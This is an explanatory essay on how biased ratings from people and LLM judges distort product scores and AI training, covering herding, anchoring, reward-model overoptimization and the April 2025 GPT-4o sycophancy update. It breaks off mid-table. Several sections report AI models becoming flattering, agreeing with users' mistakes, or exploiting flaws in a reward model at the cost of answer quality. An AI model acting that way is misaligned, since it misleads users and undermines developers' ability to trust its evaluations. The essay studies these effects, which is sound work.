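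Suppose a developer keeps only annotators who make the same choice again on at least 15 of 20 repeated pairs. Someone who picks at random has a 2% chance of passing, while someone who repeats their choice 85% of the time has a 93% chance. The developer would therefore lose about 7% of these fairly reliable annotators. People who receive many close pairs would be excluded most often, because it is reasonable to waver between two answers of nearly equal quality.

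Giving less weight to unreliable answers wastes less information than deleting them. It also lets a developer discount someone's scores for greetings while keeping their firm opinions on medical advice. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by their measures produces a better reward model. Neither method can detect a bias that affects annotators consistently, such as a shared preference for confident answers.

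### Reaching people who would not have volunteered

A chatbot company could invite randomly chosen users to rate an answer, much as the hotel group Karaman studied invited guests to post reviews. The company would then know whom it had asked and could compare those who responded with those who didn't. Random invitations help only if enough people accept. If 20% respond and 75% of them approve, the share of satisfied users among everyone invited could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. If 60% respond with the same approval rate, the range is 45% to 85%.

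It also matters when people can decline to vote. Suppose 100 users see two answers, and 20 strongly prefer answer A while 80 mildly prefer answer B. If they can skip the vote after reading, perhaps 90% of the first group vote but only 20% of the second. A then wins by 18 votes to 16. If users must decide whether to vote before they see the answers, their decision can't depend on how strongly they prefer one. If half of each group declines, B wins by 40 votes to 10, the same 4-to-1 split as among all 100 users.

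Letting people decline before they see the answers removes only the selection caused by the answers. Busy people may still decline more often, and they may prefer shorter answers. Those who accept may find they have no opinion, so they still need a "cannot judge" button. Some people with mild preferences will use it to leave, but the company can at least count them and see which comparisons they abandoned. This design needs its own trial, because an invitation before every answer could annoy users enough to change who stays.

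Reweighting can correct for the wrong mix of users or conversations. The method in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* builds on post-stratification, which estimates quality separately for each group and then combines the estimates according to the group's share of all use:

corrected approval = Σ (group's share of all conversations × approval within the group)

Suppose coding makes up 70% of a chatbot's conversations but only 40% of its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and 70% of those coding ratings are positive. Personal advice makes up the rest, and 90% of its ratings are positive. The plain average is 82% approval, and reweighting the two groups by their share of conversations lowers it to 76%. But if satisfied users in both groups are twice as likely to leave a rating as dissatisfied ones, the true figure is 62%. Reweighting therefore removes 6 points of a 20-point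 error. The other 14 points remain because satisfied users rate more often within each group, and inverse-probability weighting could remove them only if the company knew how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users were to respond.

An LLM judge can score every silent user's conversation, as Hong and Potteiger's did, but it may miss what users care about. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they could use people's feedback, but LLM judges often preferred the answers written without it. A company that wants to use a judge this way should therefore first invite a random sample of silent users to rate their conversations and compare their ratings with the judge's.

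## Do raters copy one another?

Hearing from silent customers makes the raters more representative, but their ratings can still influence one another. Someone who reviews a kettle has usually seen its average rating and may move their own score towards it, which is called herding. The effect is hard to measure because a product with good early ratings may also get good later ones on its merits.

Differences in quality can look like copying. In an invented example, half the comments on a website are good, and each reader votes for them 70% of the time and against them 30% of the time. The other half are poor, with the percentages reversed. Nobody looks at earlier votes. If the first reader votes for a comment, it is probably a good one, so the second reader votes for it 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the first reader votes against it, the second votes for it 42% of the time. An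 analyst who attributed this gap of 16 percentage points to herding would be mistaken, because it comes entirely from differences in the comments' quality.

### What one false vote did

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, solved this problem by casting the first vote themselves. Their five-month experiment covered 101,281 comments on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some comments a false upvote and others a false downvote, and left the rest alone. Good and poor comments were therefore about equally common in each group, so any lasting difference between the groups had to come from the false vote.

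After a false upvote, the next reader was 32% more likely to vote the comment up. Readers did not correct the false upvotes, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review) gives the site's mean score as 1.9, so a 25% rise is only about half a vote. But the comments with a false upvote were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, so a few of them gained much more.

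False downvotes had no lasting effect on average scores. They made readers more likely to vote a comment down, but even more likely to vote it up, apparently to correct an unfair score. The sociologist Duncan Watts told MIT News that this difference would be easier to explain if the site's readers were generally positive. If so, false downvotes might do more damage on a site with harsher readers.

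Part of the 25% rise wouldn't carry over to product ratings. The false votes attracted more voters, and on a site where most votes are positive, extra voters raise a comment's score even if nobody changes their mind. For example, a comment with seven upvotes and three downvotes has a score of 4. If five more readers vote in the same proportions, the expected score rises to 6, but the share of upvotes stays at 70%, and a star average would also stay the same.

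Some people did change their minds, however, and this is the part of the effect that should worry a shop. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the researchers observed the same users repeatedly, so they could separate changes in who voted from changes in how people voted. They found little evidence that false votes attracted different types of people, but the share of upvotes changed within groups of users.

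### When do people copy?

The experiment found herding on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but no detectable herding on economics, IT, general news or "fun". The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether the difference depends on how subjective or how emotional a topic is. Subjectivity alone is a poor explanation, since humor is highly subjective and the "fun" category showed no detectable herding. Some categories may also have had too few comments to reveal a small effect. *Meta*, a forum post about the paper, points out that the site did not sort comments by popularity. Sorting that way could produce stronger herding, because comments with high scores would also get more readers.

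People may copy less when they have a clear measure of their own experience. In the quiz markets run by Bohren and colleagues, participants' ratings closely followed their earnings even though they could see earlier ratings. A buyer judging a film or a perfume has no such figure.

The source of the earlier ratings also matters. *Do I Follow My Friends or the Crowd?* (Lee, Hosanagar and Tan, 2015) found that people rating films online followed the crowd's ratings or moved away from them, depending on the film's popularity, but always followed their friends' ratings. They also gave higher ratings when more friends could see them. An earlier draft, based on 30,628 ratings of 17 films on Flixster, found that friends had less influence than the crowd. The evidence that friends influence ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence on how their influence compares with that of strangers.

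Friends often like the same films, so they may give similar ratings without having seen each other's. Lee and colleagues tried to allow for this statistically, but they could not assign friends' ratings at random. Muchnik and colleagues did randomize votes, but the friends in their experiment were friends of the person who wrote the comment. Those friends were quicker to add upvotes after a false upvote and to counter a false downvote, which may reflect loyalty more than trust in other people's judgment.

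A company's range of products may weaken herding too. *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings* (Sunder, Kim and Yorkston, 2019) reports that firms with broader and deeper ranges can counteract the influence of both crowds and friends. One possible reason is that customers already have their own opinion of such firms.

### Does the error wear off?

If people copy praise more readily than criticism, herding should push ratings up over time. Aral suggests that this could help explain the J-shaped distribution of Amazon's ratings. Hu and colleagues told him that the students in their CD experiment, who rated the album lower than Amazon's reviewers did, had not seen any earlier ratings. Herding could therefore account for part of the gap, alongside acquisition and under-reporting bias. But copying praise would not explain why Amazon's reviewers also gave the album more one-star ratings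 than the students did.

More ratings do not always remove the error. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, model each person's rating as a mixture:

posted rating = w × displayed average + (1 − w) × own opinion

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the person copies. If w is unrelated to people's opinions, the average eventually settles at the true value. If it is related to them, the average settles at

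true average − Cov(w, opinion) / (1 − average w)

The covariance, Cov, is negative when people with low opinions copy more than people with high ones. Suppose half the buyers of a kettle think it deserves five stars and half think it deserves two, so the true average is 3.5. If everyone has a w of 0.4, the displayed average will approach 3.5. But if the satisfied buyers have a w of 0.2 and the dissatisfied ones 0.6, the covariance is −0.3, and the average will settle at 3.5 + 0.3 / 0.6 = 4.0. Dissatisfied buyers see a good rating, doubt their own experience and soften their criticism. Collecting more ratings will not remove this half-star error.

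Even when the error fades, it fades slowly. Suppose a seller posts a fake five-star review of a kettle that deserves 3.5, and every later buyer has a w of 0.4. The model implies that after 100 ratings, the fake review would still raise the average by about 0.11 stars, compared with 0.015 if nobody copied. Deleting the fake review then would leave the average about 0.09 stars too high, because the honest buyers who saw it have already raised their own ratings. Aral describes the same problem when he says that fake reviews leave a "legacy" after a site removes them.

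Kontalexi and colleagues also consider people whose willingness to copy depends on how far the displayed average is from their own opinion. If opinions are polarised, the same product can end up with either of two very different averages, depending on the first few ratings. These results come from a model, and the researchers call for experiments on how people really respond. They also cite recent work suggesting that some people exaggerate to pull the average towards their own view, the opposite of herding.

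### When an AI suggests the answer

People who rate AI answers have few chances to copy one another directly. Annotators usually work alone, and the developer combines their judgments afterwards. Visitors to Arena ask their own questions, so they do not see earlier votes on the same pair of answers. The site also hides the models' names until after the vote, which prevents a famous brand from influencing the choice. But annotators sometimes see a label that an AI has already suggested, which can sway them all in the same direction.

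*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators. In the main part of the experiment, people read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination, and decided which of 20 themes each contained. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked without help, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text or as answers already highlighted on the form.

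| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's score when people's labels count as correct | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

The F1 score in the second row is 1 when the AI and the people choose exactly the same labels. GPT-4's labels stayed the same, but the score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 because the people who were supposed to check them chose labels closer to GPT-4's. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. People working alone found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while those who saw suggestions as text found it in 19.

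A majority vote can make this kind of influence look stronger. Suppose each of five annotators has a 30% chance of choosing a doubtful label without help and a 70% chance after seeing an AI suggest it. The chance that at least three choose it rises from 16% to 84%. Majority voting works well against mistakes that people make independently, but here all five saw the same suggestion.

The suggestions may have improved the labels by reminding tired annotators of themes they would have missed. Schroeder and colleagues couldn't check this because the task had no agreed correct answers. They found that GPT-4 and another model, Llama, agreed with each other more (0.62) than either did with unaided people. The models may therefore have applied some themes differently from people, and annotators who followed the suggestions may have come to apply them as the models did.

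A second experiment did have correct answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures taken from tables in company reports. The researchers told participants that the figures came from an AI, but had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors.

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
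| Real number from the wrong year or emissions category | 77% |
| Number that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

About one in five people left the easier errors in place, and 69% missed the hardest kind. But everyone saw an AI suggestion, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes people would have made without one. Difficulty probably explains many of them. On another confusing table, only 21% of people accepted the suggested figure even though it was correct, so most people weren't simply trusting the AI on that table.

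Beck and colleagues also varied the task conditions. People rejected fewer suggestions if they had to type in the right figure each time they rejected one. Neither a bonus for the most accurate 10% nor seeing three wrong suggestions at the start made a clear difference. People with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A developer who hires only AI enthusiasts to check an AI's work may therefore get worse data, although the researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them at random.

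Measuring the harm would require both correct answers and a group working without suggestions. Neither experiment had people compare chatbot answers, but an annotation form that highlights the answer a reward model scores higher could create the same problem, and the model would then be trained on preferences it had helped to produce.

### LLM judges and other people's opinions

An LLM judge may also respond to an opinion in its instructions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a language model chose which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. The researchers added a sentence saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person (one of the researchers) backed the plan. The famous names moved the model's choices by about 13 percentage points compared with the unknown one.

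This is weak evidence of a general bias. The test used one pair of plans and 20 answers for each name, and rewording the question without changing its meaning moved the results by 8 to 28 points. A famous investor's support might also make a business more likely to succeed, in which case the model was right to consider it. An endorsement would be clearly irrelevant if the question were whether a sum was correct.

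*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) cites a study in which persuasive cues, including claims about majority opinion, raised LLM judges' scores for incorrect solutions to math problems. It also cites evidence that reasoning models remain susceptible and that letting several judges debate can strengthen the effect. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a negative cue about majority opinion lowered the scores a small Llama model gave by about two points on two reasoning tests, while a negative cue about prestige lowered them by only 0.3 to 0.5 points.

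An earlier score shown to the rater is the closest parallel to a product's displayed average. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving its previous score. That score was a random number below 4, the mark needed for acceptance. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 on average and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points, while the scores of one of the Llama models hardly changed.

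On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 responded in almost the same way whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised its new score by about 0.27. The models therefore did not simply average the old score with their own, the way people do in the model by Kontalexi and colleagues. The note also gave the attempt number, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the score from that of the other details.

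Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether this leads to wrong decisions, using marketing messages that people had already classified as following the rules or breaking them. An older AI system had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these mistakes when it couldn't see the old label, but only 11% when it could. When the researchers deliberately gave it wrong labels for another 219 messages, its accuracy on them fell from 76% to 68%.

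Telling the model to ignore the earlier judgment worked in one test and failed in another. When warned, the model was 74% accurate on the 219 messages whether or not it saw the wrong label. On the summary, the warning did not reduce the note's effect, and asking the model to reason step by step increased that effect from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

### Can a site hide or subtract the influence?

The simplest correction is to hide the earlier score, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend for LLM judges. Hiding an irrelevant score loses no useful information. If the score is informative, a developer can collect a fresh judgment first and then combine the two. The tests on marketing messages, where the correct answers were known, support this approach, since GPT-4.1 was more accurate when it couldn't see the wrong labels.

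Developers may also lose little by withholding AI suggestions from annotators. They use suggestions mainly to save time, but annotators in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues were no faster with them. Those annotators spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. If a developer needs suggestions for a slower task, Beck and colleagues recommend asking one group to find errors and another to correct them, so that nobody avoids extra work by accepting a wrong answer. This requires more people, and the researchers did not test it.

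Shops have a harder choice because displayed ratings help people decide what to buy. A shop can hide the average while someone writes a review, as Askalidis and colleagues proposed for email invitations, but the buyer may remember it from the product page. A site could also hide all ratings for a limited time, an option Reddit introduced for comment scores in 2013 to reduce "bandwagon voting". Early readers then lose any guidance the scores would have given. In the closest test where quality was known, hiding the first few ratings in the quiz markets did not raise average earnings. But those quizzes suited different age groups, so the result is weak evidence about products on which buyers agree.

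An AI leaderboard can easily wait until a person has voted to show the result, since nobody needs to know a model's name or popularity to compare two answers. The argument for waiting is that it should reduce copying, not that it has been measured to improve accuracy. Even then, a voter who learns from the results that a favourite model uses many headings may recognise its style in the next comparison.

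A site that has already shown its ratings could try to estimate people's uninfluenced opinions. *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (2024) describes earlier models that measure the strength of herding, and examines when ratings converge despite it. Rearranging the formula from Kontalexi and colleagues shows what subtracting the influence would involve:

own opinion = (posted rating − w × displayed average) / (1 − w)

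If a buyer gives four stars after seeing an average of 4.5, and w is 0.4, the formula puts her own opinion at about 3.7. It would be 3.9 if w were 0.2, and 3.3 if w were 0.6. The site therefore needs a good estimate of w, and it can't get one simply by comparing earlier and later ratings, because good products do well in both. Correctly predicting later ratings wouldn't prove that the model had recovered quality either, since herding affects those ratings too. A better test would be to compare the corrected averages with laboratory scores.

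Using one value of w for everyone also can't correct the error that arises when some buyers copy more than others. In the earlier example, the kettle's average settled at 4.0 instead of 3.5 because dissatisfied buyers copied more. The average posted rating and the displayed average are then both 4.0, so with the average w of 0.4, the formula gives (4.0 − 0.4 × 4.0) / 0.6, which is still 4.0. To fix the error, the site would have to know how much satisfied and dissatisfied buyers each copy. It could learn this by hiding the average from a random sample of reviewers, but with enough of those ratings, it could publish their average instead of using the model.

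## What happens when a model is trained on ratings that reward the wrong thing?

Unlike a misleading star average, which sends some shoppers to the wrong kettle without changing the kettles, a misleading reward model changes the answers a model gives, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If raters gave extra credit for length, the model's answers will tend to grow longer, even on questions no rater saw.

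### Picking the best of a hundred answers

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. The language model writes, say, 100 answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling. Like training, it favours high-scoring answers, but the arithmetic is easier.

Suppose that

reward = quality + 0.5 × irrelevant feature

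Quality and the feature are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 draws from such a curve is 2.51 above the average, so a reward model that scored quality alone would raise quality by 2.51. With the biased reward, the gains are

quality: 2.51 × 1 / √(1 + 0.5²) = 2.24

irrelevant feature: 2.51 × 0.5 / √(1 + 0.5²) = 1.12

The bias removes about a tenth of the possible improvement. If the feature is length, with a standard deviation of 100 words, the chosen answers are also 112 words longer than average. Users would find the answers both better and longer than before, so they might never suspect a fault in the reward model.

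### When does quality fall?

Quality rose in this example because it had no connection with the feature. Flattery is different, since an answer that praises a user's plan may leave out its flaws. If the feature has weight w in the reward and a correlation of ρ with quality, the gain from picking the best of 100 becomes

quality gain = 2.51 × (1 + wρ) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

Quality falls only if wρ is below −1. With a weight of 0.5 that can't happen, because no correlation is below −1. With a weight of 2 and a correlation of −0.6, quality falls by 0.31 and the feature rises by 2.18. So in this model, quality falls only when raters care more about the feature than about quality and the two are fairly strongly negatively correlated.

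Quality can also fall under a reward that works well on ordinary answers, if it badly overrates a rare one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The model writes answer A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward correctly places A above B but puts C above both. The paper uses the example to explain RLHF, and the same numbers give these results for best-of-n sampling:

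| Answers to choose from | Chance that C wins | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 30 | 45% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

A developer who tried four answers per question would conclude that the reward model was helping, but with 100 per question, the answers would be much worse than without it.

Experiments have produced a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model and trained other reward models on its judgments. As a language model was optimized to score well on one of these other models, it moved further from its starting point, and its gold score first rose and then fell. Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point did not measurably improve the gold score the language model reached at a given distance.

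Not every error in a reward model makes a model's answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if errors are independent of quality and very large ones are extremely rare, as on a bell curve, weakening the penalty can raise quality without limit. If very large errors are more common, a model can get an enormous reward while its answers are no better than at the start. The scores of two open reward models looked roughly bell-shaped, which is encouraging, but Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on quality, in which case their proof that quality can rise doesn't apply.

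More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises the gain by about 40%.

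These experiments treat the gold model's preferences as the truth, so they don't show that more data would correct a mistake the raters share, such as overlooking errors in confident answers.

### Do answers grow longer?

To show that preference training made a chatbot's answers long, researchers have to compare the same model before and after that training, or train copies of it on different preferences.

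In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the first kind of comparison using small Llama models and three sets of preferences.

| Source of the preferences | Average tokens before RLHF | Average tokens after RLHF | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's judgments of answers to general questions | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Votes on answers to technical questions | 203 | 257 | 53% |
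| AI-generated preferences about conversations | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The last column is based on how much the reward rose within groups of answers of similar length. On general questions it hardly rose, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. On general questions, LLM judges preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges' preference for length can't fully explain this, because when the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, those answers were even longer but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original model ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the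 target.

The reward models seem to have amplified their raters' preference for longer answers. Longer answers won only slightly more often than shorter ones in the preference data, yet the correlation between length and reward was between 0.55 and 0.72. For these models, the study is strong evidence that RLHF caused the extra length.

Later studies show that preference training can make a model's answers longer or shorter. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared two versions of a model, one trained on GPT-4o's preferences and the other on a rule based on the size of the model that wrote each answer. The version trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer. This is evidence that the labels affect length, though they came from an AI. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), direct preference optimization shortened one model's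 answers from 1,254 tokens to 921 and a second model's from 580 to 533. The first model's win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 10% to 39%. Another preference-training method, CPO, made both models' answers longer. The effect on length therefore depends on the method and the labels, and a higher win rate doesn't require longer answers.

Commercial models often write too much. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 models on 304 prompts for which a very short reply was enough, and counted the extra characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter" when asked for the largest planet in the solar system, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added facts about its size. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most concise model overall and typically wrote 23 characters more than needed, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2.

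Newer models were slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could easily be chance. The benchmark tests only finished models, so it can't show what caused the wordiness. One possible cause unrelated to human taste is GRPO, an algorithm developers use to train models on tasks with checkable answers. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites evidence that GRPO has a mathematical bias that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones.

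### Em dashes and "rather than"

Many readers see frequent em dashes as a sign of AI writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, the newer GPT-5.4 used 1.4, and two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2.

Freeburg argues that models learn to use em dashes from web text full of Markdown formatting, and that human feedback then strengthens or weakens the habit. The only before-and-after comparison shows no strengthening. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model used four em dashes in about 8,000 words before post-training and none afterwards, and its headings, lists and bold type also became rarer. Since post-training has several stages, the comparison can't show which of them caused the change.

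The evidence on stock phrases is more detailed, but it doesn't establish a cause either. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) found that the phrase "rather than" was seven times as frequent in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. When GPT-6 Sol wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers, it used the phrase about 18 times as often as the originals did.

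Raters do seem to like "rather than". In two datasets of human preferences, after adjusting for length, an answer containing the phrase would win about 55% and 58% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. Four open reward models also scored sentences higher with their "rather than" clause than with another clause of the same length. But when Zamaraeva and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, preference training did not consistently increase its use of the phrase. Preference training remains a plausible cause of the habit in commercial models, but testing this would require copies of those models from before and after preference training.

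The researchers suggest that pairwise comparisons could miss the problem because someone judging two short answers may see the phrase once and find it careful. Such a comparison cannot record the irritation of a reader who sees the phrase repeatedly. Papers from 2026 use it eight times on average. Two annotators found only about one use in ten annoying, but roughly half of the papers contained at least one use that annoyed a given annotator.

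### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second post, on 2 May, it said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

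Training can favor flattery even if the main reward signal stays sound. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and thumbs ratings have the rest, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.84 to 0.66. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

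OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and neither post reports a test in which the company removed one change at a time. The thumbs data probably contributed to the problem, but how much is unknown.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for different reasons. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. A small user trial also went well, but it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to training. Users who enjoyed flattery could therefore make the model more flattering and then approve the result. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

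Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, consider an opt-in trial phase, and put more emphasis on long-term satisfaction when using feedback. The two posts were published too early to show whether these changes worked.

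### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, provide the controlled test that the GPT-4o case lacks. They studied prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For weak training, their theory implies that

change in agreement ≈ strength of training × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

Here p is the share of answers that agree with the user's mistake before training. The reward gap is the average reward of answers that agree with the mistake minus the average reward of answers that correct it. If p is 20%, the gap is 0.5 and the training strength is 1, agreement rises by 8 percentage points. If p is 1% and the other values stay the same, agreement rises by only half a point, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

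To measure the gap, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it for each prompt, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This is good evidence that the reward drives the change, because the language model stayed the same. The model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before.

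Shapira and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, since that person may share the misconception. They haven't tested this, but it would apply to thumbs ratings and public voting on Arena.

The experiments used open models, so they don't show how often the commercial chatbots of 2026 flatter people. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found that the behaviour persisted in leading systems. The incentive probably remains too, since Claude's users gave above-average approval to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

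### Sellers respond to ratings too

Products can change too. A seller with poor ratings may build a better kettle or hire a better courier. It may also raise its rating without improving the kettle, by starting with a low price or asking only satisfied customers for reviews.

If most sellers succeed, ratings become high and nearly identical, which researchers call rating inflation. *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms* (Aziz, Li and Telang) cites earlier research in which the median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings and a seller just above the bottom tenth had 98%. Possible causes include sellers' tactics, herding and differences in who posts ratings.

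Aziz and colleagues studied the effects of displayed ratings on a food-delivery platform in Asia. The platform had previously lowered its restaurants' ratings and spread them out because too many were the same. In April 2017 it restored the old ratings in one neighbourhood, where 35 of the 48 restaurants then scored between 4.1 and 4.3. Compared with the rest of the city, people there ordered more but tried fewer new restaurants, and sales became more concentrated among popular ones. The higher scores came from a change in the formula, so better food can't explain the extra orders.

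A training score, like a product rating, can rise without any improvement in what it is supposed to measure, but the comparison with sellers fails in several ways. A seller has to guess what customers reward, waits weeks for reviews, and pays for each change to the product. A training algorithm immediately gets a score for every answer and can reinforce a habit that no developer intended. Sellers also make mistakes separately, so a shopper who dislikes one kettle can buy another, whereas a change to one AI model can reach many people at once. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI changed GPT-4o.

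Inflation is also harder to detect in pairwise comparisons than in star ratings. If every restaurant gains half a star, the platform can see its average rise. But if two equally good chatbots both become more flattering, each still wins half of its votes against the other, so a leaderboard based on those votes would show no change, even if both chatbots had become less honest.

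## Does asking for separate scores make the overall score more accurate?

In experiments, asking for separate scores has pushed the overall score both up and down, and in the one experiment that checked accuracy, the overall score became less accurate. The separate scores might still be useful. A shop could ask about the delivery and the kettle separately, so that a buyer with a late parcel can complain in the delivery score rather than the kettle's. Similarly, a separate question about honesty might expose flattery that a vote between two chatbots conceals.

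### What happened when TripAdvisor added four questions

The best evidence for separate scores comes from a change at TripAdvisor. In January 2009 the site, which had asked diners only for an overall rating, began inviting them to rate food, service, atmosphere and value too. Chen, Hong and Liu (2018), in *The Value of Multidimensional Rating Systems*, treated this as a natural experiment. Liu (2018), in *Exploring the Mechanisms of Information Sharing*, a dissertation that contains a version of the study, compares ratings of 1,207 New York restaurants on TripAdvisor and on Yelp, which kept its single rating. A new chef or menu should affect a restaurant's ratings on both sites, so the comparison removes such changes:

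effect of the new system = change on TripAdvisor − change on Yelp

After adjustment for the number of reviews, TripAdvisor's ratings rose by 0.138 stars and Yelp's fell by 0.016, an effect of 0.154 stars. In a separate test, ratings on the two sites differed by less than 0.01 stars before the change.

The researchers attribute the rise to better choices. A restaurant might average 4.5 stars because of its food, and a diner who cares mostly about service could go there and be disappointed. With separate scores, she can pick a restaurant that suits her, enjoy the meal more and rate it higher. This would be a benefit, but it wouldn't mean the overall score had become a more accurate measure of any particular meal.

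The new form could also have changed how people rated the same meal, but that alone should have raised ratings at once and then kept them level. The *Online Appendices for "The Value of Multi-dimensional Rating Systems"* report an estimated effect of 0.153 stars for 2007 to 2010 and 0.402 for the full period, which runs to 2013. A growing effect fits the idea that readers benefit as attribute scores accumulate, but it would also fit two sites drifting apart for other reasons.

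Later TripAdvisor ratings also moved closer to the average of earlier ones, while Yelp's moved further away. Liu takes this as a sign that TripAdvisor's diners were getting what they expected, but herding would produce the same pattern.

The three researchers also tested the form itself by having people read several reviews of a restaurant and then rate it on one of four forms, with or without questions about attributes. Average scores differed by no more than 0.03 points, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 0.1 points. Schneider, Weinmann and colleagues (2020), in *When the Stars Shine Too Bright*, object that these participants were summarising other people's opinions and had no experience of their own to judge.

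### How the questions pull the overall score

Schneider and colleagues ran seven experiments in which some people gave only an overall score, from one to nine stars, and others also rated attributes. The table covers four of the experiments.

| What people rated | Overall score, asked alone | Average of attribute scores | Overall score, asked after attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An imagined restaurant visit | 6.23 | 7.17 | 6.75 |
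| A stop-motion film | 5.87 | 6.68 | 6.02 |
| A martial-arts cartoon | 5.72 | 5.05 | 4.69 |
| Their own university | 6.15 | 6.65 | 6.87 |

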